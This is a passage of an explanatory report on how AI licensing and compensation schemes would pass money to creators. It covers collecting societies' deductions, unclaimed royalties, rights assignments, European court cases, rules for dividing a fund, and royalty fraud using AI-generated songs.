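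Ireland tried paying artists equally in a three-year pilot that began in 2022. The government gave €325 a week, or almost €17,000 a year, to 2,000 artists chosen by lottery from about 8,000 eligible applicants. The pilot cost roughly €34 million a year. Amodei's $3 billion could pay $20,000 each to about 150,000 American artists, or 6% of them. Equal payments would not depend on who wrote what, but they would give some creators enough to live on.

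Public ownership could also weaken governments' support for creators. If the public owned half of a developer, half of what the company paid for licences would come out of the public's share of profits. With that stake, $750 million of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors would in effect have been public money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation.

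### A tax that licences reduce

Nicholas Vincent, who contributed to the Californian plan, still prefers equal or collective payouts to individual ones. On his blog, Data Leverage, he suggests a tax that would also encourage developers to buy licences. The tax would be based on the assumption that a share of a capable model's profits, perhaps 50%, comes from data that people had made freely available. Developers could lower the tax by proving that licensed data accounted for some of the model's abilities.

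In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in profits above a normal return, $5 billion of which is taxable. If the developer shows that half of the relevant data came from licensed or otherwise approved sources, only $2.5 billion is taxable. Vincent doesn't set a tax rate, but at 20% the developer would save $500 million a year, so it would be willing to pay up to that much for licences even if it could legally train on the data for free.

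A tax discount for developers that buy data could help creators more than an ordinary dividend, because refusing to buy would cost a developer money. But the developer would choose the cheapest data that qualified. It might buy one large archive from a publisher and ignore individual writers, who would then depend on their share of the tax. Auditors would also have to judge how much each dataset had contributed to a model. They could compare versions of the model trained on different mixtures of data, which is easier than tracing the effect of a single book, but Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect.

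## How much of the money reaches the people who made the works?

A government can pay a dividend straight into people's bank accounts, but licence money usually passes through several organisations, and most of them keep some of it. Britain's licences for copying books and magazines are a useful example because the societies involved publish accounts. Schools and businesses pay the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA). It sends the writers' share to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which pays the writers. CLA's *Annual Transparency Report* (2025) gives revenue of £108.9 million for 2024-25 and payments of £95.4 million. The difference is 12% of revenue, though some of it may be money that CLA will pay out later.

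The table shows how £100 is divided along this chain. The 12% comes from CLA's figures, and the rest are assumptions: publishers take half, ALCS deducts 9%, and 15% of what remains belongs to writers nobody has identified or found.

| Step | Amount taken | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| A company buys a licence | | £100 |
| CLA's deduction | £12 | £88 |
| Publishers' half | £44 | £44 |
| ALCS's deduction | £4 | £40 |
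| Money with no known owner | £6 | £34 |

Writers receive about a third of the fee. They would get £42.50 if both societies charged nothing, or £68 if publishers took nothing. The equal split may slightly overstate the writers' share, because ALCS's *Annual Transparency Report 2024/2025* (2025) shows that the society collected £45.2 million from all sources, 47% of what CLA paid out.

Music societies' costs are in the same range. The 2025 figures below come from SoundExchange's *Unaudited Annual Report for 2025* (2026), PPL's *Annual Review 2025* (2026), the accounts of PRS for Music, and SOCAN.

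| Society | Whom it pays | Costs as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| SoundExchange (United States) | Performers and labels | 6.3% |
| PRS for Music (Britain) | Songwriters and music publishers | 8% |
| PPL (Britain) | Performers and labels | 13.1% |
| SOCAN (Canada) | Songwriters and music publishers | 13.4% |

The societies don't all count costs the same way. SoundExchange's total expenses of $88 million were 8.4% of the $1,052 million it collected, not 6.3%. A fund for AI money could collect cheaply from a dozen developers, but it would have to find and pay millions of people.

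### Money without an owner

Congress created the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC) in 2018 to collect songwriting royalties from American streaming services under a compulsory licence. The services cover its running costs, so it deducts nothing from the royalties. Even so, in February 2026 it was holding $614.9 million that it couldn't pay out, or 14.6% of all the money it had processed since 2021, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*.

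More than half of that, $328.2 million, came from recordings that The MLC couldn't match to any registered song. Another $260.5 million belonged to songs it had identified but whose owners hadn't claimed their full shares. The remaining $26.2 million was on hold because of ownership disputes, suspected overclaiming and similar problems.

Some of this money will reach its owners, but slowly. In 2021 streaming services gave The MLC $397 million in older royalties that they had never matched to owners. Five years later The MLC had paid out 58% of it, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026).

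AI licensing money would be harder to match to creators than streaming royalties. A streaming service reports which recording it played, whereas a training dataset may contain a story copied from a forum with no author's name on it. The Anthropic settlement's 91% claim rate is a poor guide to how much licensing money would reach creators, because the settlement covered only registered books and lawyers had advertised it widely.

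The rules for unclaimed royalties also affect who benefits. American law allows The MLC to eventually divide them among publishers by market share, and the publishers must pass at least half to their songwriters. Money that obscure songwriters failed to claim would then go mostly to the largest catalogues. SoundExchange must hold unpaid royalties for at least three years and may then use them to cover its costs, which benefits everyone it pays.

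### What the typical member gets

In March 2025 ALCS paid more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers, according to its *Review of the Year 2024–2025* (2025). That is an average of about £315, but most writers probably received much less.

ALCS's *September 2026 distribution* (2026) shows how uneven the payments are. The society paid £12.4 million to 31,569 members, an average of £393. But 60.6% of them received between £10 and £100, so the median payment was below £100. That group received at most £1.9 million, or 15% of the money. About 7% of members received £1,000 or more. The 0.4% who received over £10,000, about 126 people, shared at least a tenth of the money.

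September's payment is the smaller of two each year and covers only some kinds of work, mainly broadcast scripts and photocopied books. ALCS pays most members only in March, according to its *Your distribution questions answered* (2026), so the spread of payments over a full year may be different. Lifetime membership costs £36, which ALCS deducts from the first payment, so a new member who is due £50 would receive £14.

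If ALCS divided AI money in the same way, the median member would get at most about a quarter of the average. A $20 million licence that paid members $65 on average would pay the median member less than $17.

### When the creator has signed the rights away

These calculations assume that the creator has a claim on the fee, but many creators don't. A recording artist has often assigned her recordings to a label, a staff journalist's employer usually owns her articles, and an illustrator may have sold all rights to a drawing. A developer that signs with the label or publisher owes the creator nothing directly. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that two American bills on AI training, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, address copyright owners. Many working authors have transferred their copyrights and may have no right to extra pay under their contracts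 or the law.

A creator whose contract includes a share of AI fees may still receive no cash. Suppose a label gets $1,000 in AI fees for a singer's recordings. Her royalty rate is 26%, and she has $20,000 of her advance left to earn back. The label counts $260 toward her advance and keeps the whole $1,000. Most authors whose books are expected to be bestsellers never earn back their advances, so they would also receive no cash if their publishers treated AI fees as ordinary royalties.

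It is not always clear how much of the licensing money journalists will get. Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports that Kopinor, Norway's collecting society for text, paid newspapers 45 million kroner (roughly $4.5 million) in September 2026 for the training of Norwegian language models. This was the newspapers' first such payment, and the figure doesn't show how much their reporters will get. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether and how journalists will be paid for articles used in GPT-NL. Le Monde, by contrast, agreed to share a quarter of its OpenAI revenue with its journalists.

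EU law requires press publishers to give journalists an appropriate share of what online services pay under the publishers' special right, and Germany has set the minimum at a third. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* that journalists would be entitled to part of the money publishers negotiate. But the right covers only online use, and in Szpunar's view training is not online use. If the EU's highest court agrees, journalists may be able to rely on the right for chatbot answers but not for training.

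Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the cuts intermediaries are negotiating now will be hard to change once they become normal. The publishers' 25% e-book royalty is an example.

### The Amsterdam paper

In *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, posted on October 16, 2026, University of Amsterdam law professor Elena Izyumenko criticizes the European Parliament's argument, made in March, that AI companies violate creators' fundamental rights when they infringe copyright. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, she agrees that creators should share in the value of AI. But publishers, labels and studios often hold the copyrights, so stronger copyright may enrich them without raising creators' pay.

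She distinguishes an author's human right from copyright. A 1966 United Nations covenant protects an author's material interests in a work, while copyright is a property right that the author can sell. Paying a company that bought the copyright therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy the author's human right, so a government can't assume that payments to rightsholders protect authors.

Izyumenko also finds weaknesses in the alternatives. A levy on AI output could support artists in general without paying the people whose works developers used. A legal right to payment would reach those people, but each might get too little to make a material difference. A 1% charge might pay each creator $68, which supports her concern about small payments.

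The paper makes a legal argument and doesn't estimate how much money reaches creators. The covenant binds governments, not publishers, and the United States has never ratified it. The argument is most useful as a test for new laws, because legislators who apply it would check creators' income separately from rightsholders' revenue.

### Paying performers directly

American digital radio avoids several of these problems because Congress set by law how the royalties are divided. Internet and satellite radio services can play any released recording under a compulsory licence, and SoundExchange collects the royalties. Half goes to the owner of the recording, usually a label. The featured artist gets 45%, and session musicians and backing singers get 5% through two funds.

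SoundExchange pays artists directly, so a label can't keep the artist's share to recover an advance. It also sets money aside for artists who haven't registered. After costs of 6.3%, a featured artist gets about $42 of every $100. If the money went through a label at the average rate the majors paid in Britain in 2021, she would get about $26, and only after earning back any advance. Members of a band divide their share equally unless they all agree otherwise.

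Services paid $903 million under the compulsory licence in 2025, so performers' half came to about $420 million after costs. But performers are guaranteed half only when a service uses that licence. Spotify negotiates licences for its on-demand service with the labels, as the AI companies Udio and Suno did when they settled with Universal and Warner. Artists' income from those deals depends on their contracts.

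### A right that creators can't sign away

Belgium has tried to protect creators while leaving negotiations to the labels. A June 2022 law lets authors and performers who have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer claim payment directly from streaming services and video platforms. They can't waive or transfer this right, so a producer can't demand it in a contract, and only collecting societies can exercise it, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Additional Remuneration Rights for Online Streaming on Reference to the CJEU* explains.

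Google, Meta and Spotify challenged the law, as did companies belonging to Sony, Universal and Warner. The labels' opposition makes sense if services have a fixed amount to spend. Suppose a service will pay $100 for a catalogue, and the label passes on 10%, or $10, to its artists. If the law then makes the service pay the artists $20 directly, the service may cut its offer to the label to $80. The artists get $28 in total, and the label's share falls from $90 to $72. The label could later recover some of the loss by paying smaller advances.

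The case is now before the EU's highest court. In July 2026 the European Commission told the judges that the Belgian law goes beyond what EU law allows and interferes with freedom of contract (Newman, 2026, *Belgian copyright regime exceeds EU law, EU court told*). The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had argued the opposite in *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration*.

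In his November opinion on the Belgian law, which also dealt with press publishers, Szpunar took a position between the two, according to the Court of Justice of the EU. In his view, EU law allows such a right in principle, but countries must prevent a service from paying twice for the same use and must not obstruct multi-country licences. He also said rightsholders must remain free to permit a use without charge, which could weaken the right if producers can press artists to give their permission for free. The judges have not yet ruled.

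The Belgian right covers streaming, not AI training. But the thirteen governments that asked on December 3 for a right to payment from AI developers would also have to decide whether creators can sign it away.

### When publishers lost their half

European publishers have also lost money that they had shared with authors for years. Belgium charged a levy on copying equipment and split the proceeds equally between authors and publishers through a society called Reprobel. Hewlett-Packard disputed what it owed on its printers, and in November 2015 the EU's highest court ruled in that case that a country couldn't give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring them to make sure that authors benefited, at least indirectly. Its reason was that the levy compensates the people who hold the right to control copying, and EU law gives that right to authors, not publishers.

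In Germany's equivalent case, the academic author Martin Vogel objected that VG Wort, the society for writers and publishers, gave publishers a fixed share of up to half its money. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort had no right to do so, because the money belonged to the authors. VG Wort had to reclaim payments going back to 2012, and small publishers warned that repaying several years' income could ruin them. Some authors chose to let their publishers keep the money.

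The authors' victory lasted only until the end of 2016, when Germany changed its law so that publishers could take a share with the author's consent. Article 16 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive let countries give publishers a share whenever an author had transferred or licensed a right to the publisher. Germany adopted this rule in 2021 but reserved at least two-thirds for authors, unless the collecting society sets a different split. In the earlier example, a two-thirds share would bring writers £45 of each £100 instead of £34.

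Article 16 covers compensation for uses that a copyright exception allows. If the EU kept its data mining exception and attached a payment to it, publishers could therefore claim part of the money under existing rules. A new law would have to state the authors' minimum share to prevent that.

### Four ways to divide the same fund

After publishers take their share, a society still has to divide the rest among creators. Suppose three people share $1,000. A journalist has written 90 articles of 1,000 words each, a novelist has written two bestsellers totalling 200,000 words, and a historian has written eight long books that few people bought, totalling 710,000 words. Suppose also that the journalist accounts for 60% of use in AI outputs and 5% of past royalties, the novelist for 10% and 85%, and the historian for 30% and 10%.

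| Rule | Journalist | Novelist | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per work | $900 | $20 | $80 |
| By length | $90 | $200 | $710 |
| By use in outputs | $600 | $100 | $300 |
| By existing royalties | $50 | $850 | $100 |

Each of them comes out ahead under at least one rule, so a society's members are likely to disagree about which to use, and the choice may depend on who controls its board. The Anthropic settlement paid an equal amount per work, which was simple because every work was a book. If a fund covered other kinds of work, someone would have to decide whether a poem counts as one work or as a page of a larger one. Length is easy to measure and close to what developers use in training, but paying by length gives more money to padded works.

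Paying creators according to how their works are used in outputs most resembles music royalties. It suits retrieval because a developer can log which documents its system fetched. For training, it depends on tracing a model's answers back to particular works, which nobody can yet do reliably. Musical AI, a startup that raised $4.5 million in January 2026, says it can calculate each input's contribution to a generated song, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. If a developer pays by such estimates, musicians will need some way to check them.

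Dividing the money by royalties costs almost nothing because societies already have the data. But this gives the most to people who already sell well, and nothing to a blogger who has never earned a royalty. Australia's society fills some gaps in its school payments by giving certain new educational titles the median weight from past surveys, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual licence fees from schools* (2026). Societies could also combine rules. If half the $1,000 were split equally and half by royalties, the journalist would get $192 instead of $50, and the novelist would get $592.

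### False claims and machine-made works

Any rule for dividing the money can attract people who claim payment for works they didn't make. Two men in Arizona told YouTube they owned more than 50,000 songs and collected over $23 million in royalties before prosecutors caught them. They mostly chose songs that nobody was already collecting royalties for, and the unclaimed money in an AI fund would be exposed to the same fraud.

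AI also makes it easy to invent the works themselves. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, and said he had collected more than $10 million. The MLC had noticed the pattern and withheld its payments to him. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated. These tracks drew only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of that listening to be fraudulent.

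An equal payment per work is the easiest rule to exploit. If someone added 900 AI-written articles to the example, the newcomer would take $900 and the journalist's share would fall from $900 to $90. Payment by length would give the newcomer $474. Payment by existing royalties would give the newcomer nothing unless the articles sold, which is why Smith needed fake listeners.

American copyright law requires a human author, so no one can claim payment for purely machine-made works under a copyright licence. But a collecting society can't always tell who wrote a text, especially when a person has edited a model's draft. A fund for past training could accept only works published before a model's training data were collected, or before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. An annual licence for new works can't use such a cut-off without excluding new writers.

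A society could instead verify each member's identity and cap what one person can claim. This would stop a single account from registering a million pamphlets, but it would add paperwork for genuine authors. Checking a claim by hand could easily cost more than a $17 payment, so the society would probably check only the larger claims. A fraudster could then avoid checks by spreading works across many names to keep each claim small.
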